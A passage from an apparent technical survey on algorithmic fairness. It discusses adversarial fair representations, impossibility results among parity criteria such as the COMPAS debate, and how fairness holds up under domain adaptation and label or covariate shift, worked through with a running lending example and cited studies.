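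| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Joint error | Accuracy gap | Demographic parity gap | Floor on joint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.115 | 0.189 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.116 | 0.190 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.106 | 0.113 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.106 | 0.032 | 0.164 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.112 | 0.028 | 0.168 |

Errors rise as the parity gap falls, as Zhao and Gordon expected, but the theorem explains little of the rise. Even without an adversary, the joint error was 0.275, already above the theorem's lower bound of 0.196 for exact parity. The theorem therefore does not rule out the network reaching full parity without any increase in joint error.

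Adding an adversary with a weight of 5 cut the parity gap by five sixths and raised overall error by less than one percentage point. Increasing the weight from 5 to 50 narrowed the gap by only another 0.004 and added 3.5 points of error. That last increase in error probably comes more from the adversary damaging useful features than from an unavoidable conflict between parity and accuracy.

The accuracy gap barely moved, from 0.115 to 0.112. The joint error and the gap together imply that men's error rate rose from about 0.195 to 0.236 and women's from 0.080 to 0.124, so both groups lost about the same amount. Zhao and Gordon explain this with an upper bound. The accuracy gap is at most the sum of three terms:

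- the noise, meaning the error rate of the best possible predictor for each group, added over the two groups;
- the total variation distance between the groups' inputs to the classifier;
- the share of people for whom the two groups' best predictors disagree, measured in whichever group makes it smaller.

The adversary works only on the distance. Zhao and Gordon attribute the remaining gap on Adult to the noise and the disagreement.

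By an argument like the proof above, the bound's three terms always add up to at least the difference in base rates, because that difference has to come from different inputs, different best predictors or noise. On Adult the bound can therefore never guarantee a gap below 0.196, and the network's gap was already well below that before any training for fairness. Zhao and Gordon conclude that fair representations lead to accuracy parity when the groups' best predictors are close, but this guarantee is useful only when the base rates are close too.

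### Criteria that exclude each other

Under equalized odds, the gap between two groups' approval rates equals the difference in their base rates times the difference between the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR). When base rates differ, the approval rates can match only if TPR = FPR, which means that repayers are no more likely to get a loan than defaulters. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives an example with mortgages. A bank has 6,000 older applicants, a third of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 younger applicants, a tenth of whom would. It preselects 30% of each group, with a TPR and FPR of 0.3 in both. Demographic parity and equalized odds hold exactly, but the selection is no better than choosing applicants at random.

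Many legal frameworks rely on demographic parity because an auditor can check it without knowing the true labels. Bargh and colleagues, at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, recommend comparing the groups' base rates before enforcing it.

Requiring only one of the two rates to match removes the contradiction but still reduces accuracy. The lender could keep a true positive rate of 0.8 in both groups and still approve 56% of group 1, but it would have to approve 320 of that group's 700 defaulters. Group 1's error rate would then be 0.38.

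The conflict between equalized odds and predictive rate parity became well known through COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use and the source of the dataset of the same name. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. Northpointe, its developer, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings can be right.

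Let p be a group's base rate and PPV the share of people rated high risk who do reoffend. True positives make up p × TPR of a group and false positives make up (1 − p) × FPR. The ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV, so

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If PPV and TPR are the same in both groups but the base rate p is not, the false positive rates must differ. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When PPV and TPR are equal, the false positive rate is proportional to p/(1 − p), which is 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants, so the rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also had a higher true positive rate for Black defendants, which widens the difference.

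Chouldechova also calculated how unequal false positive rates can affect prison sentences if a judge gives everyone rated high risk the longest sentence allowed and everyone else the shortest. Among people who do not reoffend, the gap between the groups' average sentences equals the difference in false positive rates times the difference between the longest and shortest sentences. If the sentences differ by four years and the false positive rates by 0.2, people in the group with the higher rate who do not reoffend would serve almost ten months more on average.

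*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) describes an exception to the conflict. If a classifier makes no false positives, PPV is 1 in both groups whatever the base rates. For the lender, this would mean approving only applicants who are certain to repay. Predictive rate parity would still fail among refused applicants, because a larger share of those in group 0 would have repaid.

### Scores instead of yes-or-no decisions

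Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores between 0 and 1. They require calibration within each group and "balance", meaning that people with the same true label have the same average score in both groups. Unless the groups have equal base rates, only a score that predicts every label perfectly meets both requirements.

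The lender's numbers are enough to see why. Let x be the average score of defaulters and y the average score of repayers, the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so

0.4x + 0.6y = 0.6 and 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3.

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1. Every defaulter scores 0 and every repayer scores 1.

Calibration also rules out demographic parity. Calibrated scores average 0.6 in one group and 0.3 in the other, so they can't have the same distribution in both. For the same reason, demographic parity and predictive rate parity can't hold together.

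Kleinberg and colleagues show that approximate versions of their conditions force approximately perfect prediction or approximately equal base rates, but they don't say how close. Smola and Smola derive a limit for calibrated scores. They take the larger of the two differences between groups in average score, one among repayers and one among defaulters, and divide it by the difference in base rates. The result is an upper limit on the average distance between score and label. If the lender tolerates a difference of 0.05, its score has to be within 0.17 of the truth on average, which is demanding. With the COMPAS base rates, which differ by 0.132 in their version of the data, the same tolerance gives a limit of 0.38, while a score of 0.5 for everybody would be off by 0.5. The conflict is therefore much milder when base rates are close. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* cites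 a 2023 study which similarly found that allowing small violations often made several criteria feasible at once, especially for accurate models.

These theorems also assume that the label is binary, which may not fit the application. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives a counterexample for other outcomes, and another can be built from missed loan payments. Suppose borrowers miss 0, 1, 2 or 3 payments, and a model predicts 0.5 for everyone who will miss 0 or 1 and 2.5 for everyone who will miss 2 or 3. If the borrowers who get each prediction divide evenly between its two outcomes, the predictions are calibrated, and borrowers with the same outcome get the same prediction whatever their group. This holds even though the model is imperfect, and even if one group has far more borrowers who will miss 2 or 3 payments.

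The other assumption is that a single score has to meet every condition. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes how Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar avoid this assumption. They require the scores to be calibrated, but require equal error rates only of the decisions based on those scores. They give conditions under which such scores exist. This helps if the people who read the score are not the people the decision affects. It doesn't help an approved applicant in group 1, because Chouldechova's equation still applies to the decisions.

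### Equalized odds with accuracy parity

Equalized odds and accuracy parity get along better. In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao and colleagues give an exact formula for the pattern in the lender's original numbers, where the error rates matched because the false positive rate equalled the false negative rate (FNR). Under equalized odds,

error gap = difference in base rates × |FPR − FNR|.

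Requiring FPR = FNR is weaker than requiring accuracy, since rates of 0.3 and 0.3 satisfy it just as 0.01 and 0.01 do. Enforcing it can still reduce accuracy, as it did for CFair on Adult.

Real classifiers satisfy equalized odds only approximately. For these classifiers, Zhao and colleagues prove that the error gap is at most the base-rate difference times the balanced error rate, plus twice the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. This bound justifies CFair's objective, which reduces both the balanced error rate and the gaps in true and false positive rates. The bound can be loose. For a lender with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups, the bound is 0.09, while the actual error gap is 0.03.

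Equalized odds also limits the demographic parity gap to at most the base-rate difference, which is the gap of a perfect classifier. For any classifier that does better than chance, Zhao and Gordon's lower bound on the joint error then shrinks to the base-rate difference times the balanced error rate, so it is zero for a perfect classifier.

Accuracy parity and predictive rate parity can both hold under similar conditions. If approvals and refusals are wrong equally often in every group, say 20% of each, then every group has an error rate of 20%, however many of its members the lender approves. The table lists all pairs of criteria for yes-or-no decisions when base rates differ.

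| Pair | Can both hold? |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity, equalized odds | only if the decision is unrelated to the label |
| Demographic parity, predictive rate parity | never |
| Equalized odds, predictive rate parity | only if the decision is always right (or always wrong) |
| Demographic parity, accuracy parity | yes, with an error of at least half the base-rate difference in each group |
| Equalized odds, accuracy parity | yes, if FPR = FNR |
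| Accuracy parity, predictive rate parity | yes, if approvals and refusals are wrong equally often |

### Limits on what any representation can keep

The bounds so far concern error rates. In *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, Zhao and colleagues ask how much information about the label a representation can keep if it contains none about the group. They assume that the inputs determine both the label and the group. The lowest possible cross-entropy is then

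difference in base rates × H(A),

where H(A) is the entropy of the group, a measure of how evenly the population divides. With two groups of equal size it is 1 bit, so the lender's floor is 0.3 bits.

The best representation for the lender has three values. One covers the 30% of each group that the lender can identify as repayers, and another covers the 40% of each group that it can identify as defaulters. The remaining 30% of each group are repayers in group 0 and defaulters in group 1. They have to share a value because separate values would reveal their group. Among them, guessing the label is exactly as hard as guessing the group.

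This also explains why the formula's floor is highest when the groups are equally large. If group 1 is only a tenth of applicants, H(A) falls to 0.47 bits and the floor to 0.14. Nine tenths of the people who share the third value are now repayers, so a classifier can treat them all as repayers and usually be right. Nearly all the remaining errors fall on the minority, so a low overall error does not show that demographic parity preserved accuracy for both groups.

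Zhao and colleagues turn the result into a test of whether a better representation than Z exists. The test adds two ratios. The first is the information Z contains about the group divided by the information the label contains about the group. The second is the cross-entropy of predicting Y from Z divided by the floor. A sum above 1 means that another representation could be more accurate without revealing more about the group, or reveal less without losing accuracy. In this form, the test assumes that inputs determine labels. If loan files leave doubt about who will repay, the sum can exceed 1 even for the best representation available.

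For numerical outcomes and squared error, the tradeoff between parity and accuracy can be calculated as a full curve. If the correlation between group and outcome is 0.3, features that explain none of the variance in group membership can explain at most 91% of the variance in the outcome. Allowing them to explain 1% of the variance in group membership raises that limit to about 96%. The first small departure from parity allows a large gain in accuracy here, although 1% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.1, which is larger than the percentage suggests.

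For yes-or-no decisions the exchange rate is constant. Smola and Smola define the predictive signal in a group as |TPR − FPR|, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect classifier. They prove that

signal ≤ (demographic parity gap + equalized odds gap) / difference in base rates,

where the equalized odds gap is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. The lender's original classifier has gaps of 0.18 and 0, which allow a signal of 0.6, exactly what it has. After the adjustment for demographic parity, the gaps are 0 and 0.21. So the total has gone up, while the signal in group 1 has gone down from 0.6 to 0.5. By this measure the adjustment was simply a bad trade, though a lender that cares only about approval rates would disagree.

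Suppose the lender's groups are the same size, and it requires exact equalized odds and a demographic parity gap of at most 0.05. By a related bound from Smola and Smola, its overall error is then at least 0.375, compared with 0.45 if it refused everyone.

They compared methods with this limit on Adult, COMPAS and Californian census data. Most of the representations they trained, using an adversary, an MMD penalty or prototypes, fell well below the limit. Randomised thresholds chosen separately for each group came close to it on Adult and the Californian data, but the COMPAS test set was too small to determine whether they did there. These thresholds require knowing each person's group when the decision is made, whereas a fair representation is useful precisely when nobody can or should use that information. Some of the representations' shortfall may come from not using it.

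The same experiment measured how much signal is lost under exact equalized odds. In all 30 runs, the largest signal compatible with this criterion was the best that a threshold could achieve in the group that was harder to predict. To match that level, the other group lost about 13% of its signal on Adult, 17% on COMPAS and 1% in California. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) argues that matching error rates often reduces accuracy little or not at all, whereas demographic parity tends to reduce it. The California result fits that view, but the other two suggest that the loss depends on how much the groups differ in predictability.

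Smola and Smola make a broader claim, that a model can pass any finite list of fairness criteria and still fail another one. Each criterion compares one average between the groups, and if the groups' data differ at all, some other average will differ, even when base rates are equal. When they matched the most informative averages, a tenth of the measured difference between groups still remained after 2 criteria on COMPAS, 12 on Adult and 30 in California. However, the failed criterion may be one that nobody has reason to care about, so a lender would still do better to choose a criterion for its consequences than to keep adding to the list.

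## What happens when groups and domains are aligned at once?

A lender that moves into a new market wants its features to have similar distributions in the source and the target, so that its classifier still works, and in both groups, so that the classifier meets a parity criterion. Applicants fall into four cells, one for each combination of domain (source or target) and group (0 or 1). The obvious design trains one encoder against two adversaries, one predicting the domain and the other predicting the group. Even if both adversaries fail, the classifier can still have large errors or a large parity gap in the target.

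### Domains that match perfectly

In the interval example from Zhao and colleagues, perfect alignment made every classifier's source and target errors sum to 1. The original inputs satisfied covariate shift, since a single rule labelled both domains correctly. The encoder removed that property by mapping inputs with opposite labels to the same features.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the target error is at most the sum of three terms: the source error, a divergence between the domains' features, and the rate at which the correct labels for the same features differ between domains. In the example, the first two terms can be 0 while the last is 1. The bound therefore explains the failure, but it can't be used to predict it without target labels, which are needed to measure the last term.

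Different base rates across domains also cause errors. Suppose a recession lowers the share of applicants who would repay from 0.6 to 0.3. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that uses them approves the same share of applicants in each. Zhao and Gordon's bound for groups also applies to domains, so the error rates in the two domains add up to at least 0.3, the difference between the base rates.

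The earlier bound by Zhao and colleagues uses the Jensen–Shannon distance d, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap:

source error + target error ≥ ½ × [d(labels) − d(features)]².

Here d(labels) measures how much the two domains' label distributions differ, d(features) measures how much their features differ, and the bound applies when d(labels) is larger. For the recession with perfectly matched features, the bound is only 0.033. It is weaker than the bound from counting wrong decisions because it relates the change in base rate to the square root of each error rate rather than to the error rate itself.

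The bound still holds when each domain has its own encoder. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows that it also holds when the adversary receives the classifier's predictions along with the features. A low bound does not guarantee a low error. In the interval example, the base rates are equal, so both lower bounds are 0, but the joint error is 1.

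Zhao and colleagues also ran domain-adversarial training on three sets of digit images, MNIST, USPS and SVHN, in which the ten digits are not equally common. On all four source-target pairs, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. They saw a similar pattern with larger networks on artificially unbalanced data. This fits the theory, although the encoder may also have been matching one digit in the source with another in the target, which would lower accuracy even with equal label distributions. Either way, a lender without target labels would not know when to stop training, because it could not tell when target accuracy had peaked.

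### Matched domains, unmatched groups

Matching two domains does not match the groups inside them. Suppose the representation is a single bit Z, 1 for applicants who would repay and 0 for everyone else. Suppose also that the two groups are the same size in the target domain.

| Share with Z = 1 | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Group 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Everyone | 0.5 | 0.5 |

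The lender approves everyone with Z = 1 and is always right. Half of all applicants have Z = 1 in each domain, so a domain adversary does no better than chance. Neither does a group adversary trained on the source. Yet the demographic parity gap rises from 0 in the source to 0.8 in the target. Equalized odds holds in both domains, as it does for any perfect classifier, so a lender that had chosen that criterion would have no violation to correct.

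Equalized odds can also fail undetected if the labels change. Let half of every cell have Z = 1, and let group 1 in the target repay exactly when Z = 0. All four cells have the same distribution of Z, and demographic parity holds in both domains. But the lender is wrong about every member of group 1 in the target, so that group's true positive rate is 0, compared with 1 for group 0. This is the same failure as in the interval example, but confined to one group.

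If the lender knows who belongs to which group in the target, it can also train the group adversary there, which would expose the gap of 0.8. It should not simply pool the two domains, because opposite gaps cancel. Suppose Z = 1 for 10% of group 0 in the source and 90% in the target, and the reverse for group 1. If all four group-domain cells are the same size, Z averages one half in each group and in each domain. Neither adversary can do better than guessing, even though the demographic parity gap is 0.8 in both domains. An adversary that predicts the cell, or that receives the domain as an input, would detect the difference.

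### The cost of matching all four cells

The group bound applies to any two cells, so their error rates add up to at least the difference in their base rates minus the difference in their approval rates. If the features match in all four cells, the approval rates match too, and the error rates of any two cells add up to at least the difference in their base rates. In the table above, the target groups have base rates of 0.9 and 0.1, so matching their features would raise the sum of their error rates from 0 to at least 0.8.

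Suppose a recession cuts the share of repayers from 0.6 to 0.2 in group 0 and from 0.3 to 0.1 in group 1. If all cells are matched, the lender approves the same share r of each cell, and each cell's error rate is at least the absolute difference between r and that cell's base rate.

| Cell | Base rate | Lowest error, r = 0.2 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, group 0 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
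| Source, group 1 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Target, group 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Target, group 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Sum | | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Demographic parity within each domain separately would allow a sum of 0.4. Matching the domains as well raises the minimum to 0.6.

The lender also has no way to find the best r, because it trains on source labels. If the source groups are equally large, every r from 0.3 to 0.6 allows the same minimum source error, so the lender has no basis for choosing 0.3 over 0.45, although the target's minimum joint error is twice as high at 0.45. An r of 0.2 would be better still for the target, but its minimum source error is higher.

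### Matching within label classes

The alternative is to match features only among people with the same label, as LAFTR and CFair do for groups. *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (Luo and Ren, 2024) proves that if base rates differ between domains, no encoder can match the domains both overall and within every label class, provided that the classes' feature distributions are linearly independent (none is a weighted combination of the others). With two classes, this condition holds whenever repayers' and defaulters' feature distributions differ. Even if each class's distribution is the same in both domains, the overall distributions differ because they mix the classes in different proportions. Demographic parity and equalized odds conflict for the same reason.

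Tachet des Combes and colleagues call the class-by-class condition generalized label shift (GLS). A representation satisfies it if the features within each label class have the same distribution in both domains. Ordinary label shift requires this of the raw inputs, which is unrealistic when, say, the source images are synthetic and the target images are photographs. GLS requires it only of the features, such as the outlines of handwritten digits, which might match across two datasets even if the images don't.

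In effect, GLS is equalized odds with the domain in place of the group. Any classifier on such features has the same true and false positive rates in both domains, so its source and target errors add up to at most twice the larger of its false positive and false negative rates. (Tachet des Combes and colleagues call that larger rate the "balanced error rate", a name that usually means the average of the two rates and in CFair's objective means their sum.) If a lender's classifier has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2, the two errors add up to at most 0.4, however far the base rate moves.

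Without target labels, the encoder can't compare the classes directly. Tachet des Combes and colleagues use weights instead:

1. On the source, the lender measures how often its classifier approves repayers (0.8) and defaulters (0.2).
2. In the target, it counts all approvals, say 38% of applicants.
3. If GLS holds, the rates from step 1 also apply in the target, so the target base rate b satisfies 0.8b + 0.2(1 − b) = 0.38, and b = 0.3.
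4. If the source base rate is 0.6, each source repayer gets a weight of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and each source defaulter a weight of 0.7/0.4 = 1.75.
5. The encoder matches the target features to the weighted source features, and the label loss uses the same weights.

With more classes, step 3 becomes a system of equations. Solving it exactly is unstable on small samples, so they use least squares and require the weights to be non-negative. They added this procedure to domain-adversarial training and two other algorithms, and report that it improved all three, with very large gains when the label distributions differed greatly.

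The method is somewhat circular, because step 3 assumes the property that training is supposed to produce. It also fails if the classifier approves repayers and defaulters equally often. Matching the weighted features is necessary for GLS but not sufficient in general. It is sufficient if the features form separate clusters, each with a single label that is the same in both domains. In the interval example, the classifier is perfect on the source and approves half of the target, so the estimated weights are 1, and the features match exactly. Every check available to the lender passes, but the clusters' labels are swapped between the domains, so every target prediction is wrong.

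A single set of weights also can't correct for shifts that differ between groups. In the example where the shares of repayers in the two groups moved to 0.9 and 0.1, the overall base rate stayed at one half, so the estimated weights are again 1. But repayers are 1.8 times as common in group 0 as they were in the source, and a fifth as common in group 1. A lender that wants to match each group separately needs separate weights, which requires knowing group membership in the target. If all four cells then match within each label class, equalized odds holds in both domains, but the demographic parity gap still depends on the base rates in each domain.

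*Robust Domain Adaptation* (Bouvier, Very and colleagues, 2020) attaches weights to feature values rather than to labels. Its bound on the target error has one term for whether the features match across domains and another for whether matching features have the same labels. Without weights, both terms can be zero only if the joint distribution of features and labels is the same in both domains, which label shift rules out. With weights, both are zero if the probability of each label given the features is the same in both domains and the weights correct for the difference in feature distributions.

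When Bouvier and colleagues strongly altered the source's label distribution in experiments, methods that only matched features deteriorated considerably, while theirs held up. But measuring the second term requires target labels, for which they substitute the classifier's predictions. In the interval example, those predictions would agree perfectly with the source labels, so their method would fail to detect the problem too.

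### Which kind of matching do the data allow?

A representation might keep its overall feature distribution constant across domains (marginal invariance), its feature distribution within each label class (class-conditional invariance), or the probability of each label given the features (predictive invariance). The process that generates the data determines which of these it can achieve without losing accuracy.

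Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, give the example of a model that screened retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand. Its performance varied between clinics, partly because of room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops. Such nuisances affect the photograph but not the disease. They can still be associated with the disease, for example if staff more often leave the light on for patients with poor sight, and the strength of that association may vary between clinics. The useful features, such as damaged blood vessels, are those the nuisances do not affect. Wang and Veitch prove that domains of this kind have one of three causal structures.

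Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, connect these structures to fairness by putting the group in the place of the domain.

| Causal structure | Example | What stays constant | Parity criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal: the label causes the input | eye disease, from retinal photographs | useful features within each label class | equalized odds |
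| Confounded descendant: useful features cause the label | disease, from a large set of medical tests | chance of the label given the useful features | calibration, predictive rate parity |
| Confounded outcome: a changing hidden cause affects the label but not the useful features | whether readers find a product review helpful | useful features overall | demographic parity |

They prove that an accurate representation can satisfy only the invariance that the true structure implies. For example, if an eye disease is more common at one clinic, damaged vessels are more common there too, so the overall distribution of features cannot match across clinics. An ambiguous photograph is also more likely to mean disease at that clinic, so the probability of disease given the features differs too. Only the distribution of features among patients with the same diagnosis is unaffected by the difference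 in prevalence.

Behnam and Wang call this a causal counterpart of the impossibility results for parity criteria, and it has much the same exceptions. The theorem assumes "faithfulness", meaning that no two quantities are independent by coincidence. This excludes equal base rates and perfect predictors. For instance, the bit Z that always equals the label satisfies both class-conditional and predictive invariance. The proof also relies heavily on faithfulness. It shows that the useful features themselves violate the other two invariances, but for every other accurate representation, Behnam and Wang define the smallest possible violation and assume it is positive under faithfulness.

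The step from domains to groups requires group membership to affect the data only through the hidden common cause, but a patient's sex, for example, directly affects a chest X-ray. Even when the features are predictively invariant, yes-or-no decisions based on them may not satisfy predictive rate parity. Suppose that in both groups, applicants with one feature value repay 90% of the time and those with another repay 60%, and the lender approves them all. If group 0 mostly has the first value and group 1 mostly the second, approved applicants in group 0 will repay more often.

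Behnam and Wang's method, SaCRL, estimates the structure from data. It measures how far a representation is from each of the three invariances and gives most weight in training to the one the representation violates least. On synthetic data with three domains and 5,000 samples, it picked the right structure in at least 95% of runs. In tests on one structure with 2,000 samples, it was right in 89% of runs with three domains but only 71.5% with two. A sensitive attribute with two groups provides only two domains, so the method is least reliable in the most common fairness problem.

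Accuracy was less impressive. In one test, a model had to distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour matched the label for 90% and 80% of images in the two training domains, but only 10% in the target domain. SaCRL identified the anti-causal structure in 92% of runs.

| Method | Invariance it enforces | Target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 27.2 |
| IRM | predictive | 21.3 |
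| CIRCE | class-conditional | 10.3 |
| SaCRL | chosen from the data | 45.2 |

IRM enforced the wrong invariance and did worse than ordinary training, as the theory predicts. CIRCE targeted the right one but did worst of all, apparently because its penalty was too weak to stop the network from using colour. Even SaCRL, whose penalty weight Behnam and Wang chose using target accuracy, scored below the 50% or so expected from guessing. Training can therefore fail to achieve the right invariance even when it is known.

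A loan file probably mixes structures. Income helps cause repayment, while past missed payments may be symptoms of the same difficulties that lead to default. Behnam and Wang describe an extension that assigns a structure to each input variable, which seems closer to what a lender would need.

### Equalized odds as robustness: chest X-rays

Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, study the anti-causal case in more detail, using pneumonia as the label and sex as the sensitive attribute, both of which affect the X-ray. They consider domains that differ only in how strongly sex and pneumonia are associated, with the overall share of pneumonia patients fixed. They assume that pneumonia affects the X-ray only through features that a model can recover from it and that sex does not influence.

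Under these conditions, a model whose scores meet equalized odds in the source has the same average loss in every such domain. Its average loss among pneumonia patients is the same for women and men, so it doesn't change if the target has more men among them. The same is true for healthy patients. The best stable model uses only the features that sex does not influence, and it meets equalized odds. It does not meet demographic parity unless sex and pneumonia are unrelated. A model that also used sex would be more accurate in the source, so requiring equalized odds reduces accuracy there, but it does not reduce the accuracy of the best stable model.

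They tested this on 21,232 X-ray studies from the CheXpert dataset. They left out many healthy women to make a training set in which 30% of patients had pneumonia, 90% of the pneumonia patients were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. They then varied the 90% figure from 10% to 95% in six test sets. One network had no fairness penalty, and three used an MMD penalty on the features in different ways.

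The network without a penalty was the most accurate on the training mix, but its accuracy fell quickly as the mix changed. Matching women and men overall made the model use sex in the opposite direction. About 79% of the women and 5% of the men in the training set had pneumonia, so equal average scores required lowering the women's scores.

Matching within each label class should have removed the dependence on sex, but some remained. The training batches had 64 images, so an average batch contained about 17 women with pneumonia and only two men with pneumonia, too few for a reliable comparison. The remaining method weighted patients so that sex and pneumonia were unrelated, and then matched the sexes overall. It lost some accuracy on the training mix, but was the most accurate on the mixes that differed most from the training mix and had a smaller equalized odds gap than class-by-class matching.

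The weights are also risky, since each man with pneumonia counts 6.6 times and each woman with pneumonia only 0.38 times. Makar and D'Amour suggest choosing between the two methods by measuring the class-by-class distance on training and validation data. If the two measurements differ a lot, the weighted method is probably better.

Across the four models, a smaller equalized odds gap went with a steadier loss, as the theory predicts, but a smaller demographic parity gap did not. For example, matching the sexes overall gave a smaller demographic parity gap than the weighted method but a less steady loss. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though the test favoured it. Makar and D'Amour created the association between sex and pneumonia and changed nothing else, whereas hospitals also differ in their equipment and in how common pneumonia is.

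The assumptions fail when the group changes how a disease appears, as with heart conditions that look very different in a child's electrocardiogram and an adult's. The assumptions also fail when the inputs cause the label, as when a model predicts heart disease from environmental risk factors. Makar and D'Amour cite earlier work by Veitch and others showing that in some settings of the second kind, demographic parity is compatible with the best robust predictor.

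## When does a classifier that is fair in the source stay fair in the target?

If a lender enters a new market without retraining its classifier, its parity gaps can change because the applicants are different. Suppose group 1's base rate is 0.3 in the source and 0.5 in the target, while group 0's stays at 0.6. Within each group, the distribution of applications is unchanged among repayers and among defaulters. The table shows what happens in the target to the lender's original classifier, which satisfies equalized odds, and to the one it adjusted for demographic parity.

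| Gap between groups in | Original, source | Original, target | Adjusted, source | Adjusted, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share approved | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.10 |
| True positive rate | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| False positive rate | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Error rate | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Share of the approved who repay | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

The lender accepted extra bad loans to achieve demographic parity in the source, but the adjusted classifier no longer satisfies it in the target. The original classifier is closer to demographic parity there than the adjusted one.

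### Base rates that change within groups

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* proves that this pattern is general. If applications from a group's repayers look the same in the source and the target, the classifier approves the same share of them, even if the number of repayers changes. The same is true for defaulters, so equalized odds and equal opportunity carry over exactly. Ordinary label shift is not enough, because the assumption must hold within each group.

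Approval rates do depend on how many repayers there are:

approval rate = FPR + base rate × (TPR − FPR).

Group 1's base rate rose by 0.2, so the group's approval rate rose by 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 under the original classifier and by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 under the adjusted one. Under a perfect classifier, it would have risen by the full 0.2. The original classifier's gap shrank only because the base rates moved closer together. If group 1's base rate had fallen to 0.1 instead, the gap would have grown to 0.30.

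For demographic parity to hold in both domains, the change in base rate times (TPR − FPR) must be the same in the two groups, unless the classifier is useless. With the adjusted classifier, group 0's base rate would have had to rise by 0.167 to preserve parity when group 1's rose by 0.2, which would be a coincidence. The paper also remarks that parity holds when both base rates change by the same proportion, but this does not follow from its theorem. If both rose by a fifth, the adjusted classifier would approve 63% of group 0 and 59% of group 1.

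Predictive rate parity has a similar condition. By Chouldechova's equation, the odds of repayment among a group's approved applicants equal the odds among all its applicants times TPR/FPR. A classifier that has parity in the source therefore keeps it in the target only if these overall odds change by the same factor in both groups.

In simulations that satisfied the assumption, the equalized odds gap stayed near 0.03 while the demographic parity gap ranged from almost 0 to over 0.2. This mostly confirms the algebra. A test on the Adult dataset, resampled so that the two sexes had base rates of 0.20 and 0.25, is more informative. An ordinary classifier had a demographic parity gap of 0.149. With exact equalized odds, the gap would have been at most 0.05, so most of it came from unequal error rates, which similar base rates do not correct.

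The same result holds for representations. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) prove that features whose distributions match across groups within each label class still match in this way after base rates change, while features whose distributions match only overall generally do not. For example, the adjusted classifier's decision is a one-bit representation. The bit is 1 for 56% of each group in the source, but for 56% of one group and 66% of the other in the target, so an adversary that could only guess group membership in the source can do better in the target.

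Parikh and colleagues suggest that the assumption would hold if a new contraceptive pill made a disease more common among women but not men. That seems plausible if the new cases resemble the old ones, but if they are mostly milder, the inputs within the positive class change too. Another of their examples, updated diagnostic criteria that fit one group better, looks doubtful because changing which patients count as positive can also change the inputs within that class.

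The lender can track these changes without target labels. It can measure the demographic parity gap by counting approvals in each group. It can also use Tachet des Combes and colleagues' method to estimate the target base rate separately for each group, then calculate the group's error rate and the repayment rate among its approved applicants. The sampling error in the estimated base rate grows as TPR − FPR shrinks, so a weak classifier gives poor estimates.

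These estimates depend on the assumption and do not fully test it. The assumption does imply that each group's target applications are a mixture of the source's repayers and defaulters, which can be checked. If they are not, the assumption is false, but it may be false even if they are, because target repayers could resemble source defaulters and vice versa.

### Shifts of limited size

Before any target data arrive, the lender can only ask how large the gap could become if the shift stays within some limit. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, derive such limits for two kinds of shift. When base rates change within groups, equalized odds needs no bound because it does not change. For demographic parity between two groups, they prove that

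target gap ≤ source gap + c₀ + c₁,

where c for each group is the largest possible change in its base rate times |TPR − FPR|. For the adjusted classifier this gives 0 + 0.10 = 0.10, exactly the gap in the table. For the original classifier it gives 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.30, five times the actual 0.06. The bound adds every change as if it widened the gap, and 0.30 is indeed what would happen if group 1's base rate fell by 0.2. A lender that knows which way base rates are moving can do better with the formula for the approval rate.

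Under covariate shift, the bound for demographic parity has the same form, but with

c = √(β(1 − β) × variance of w).

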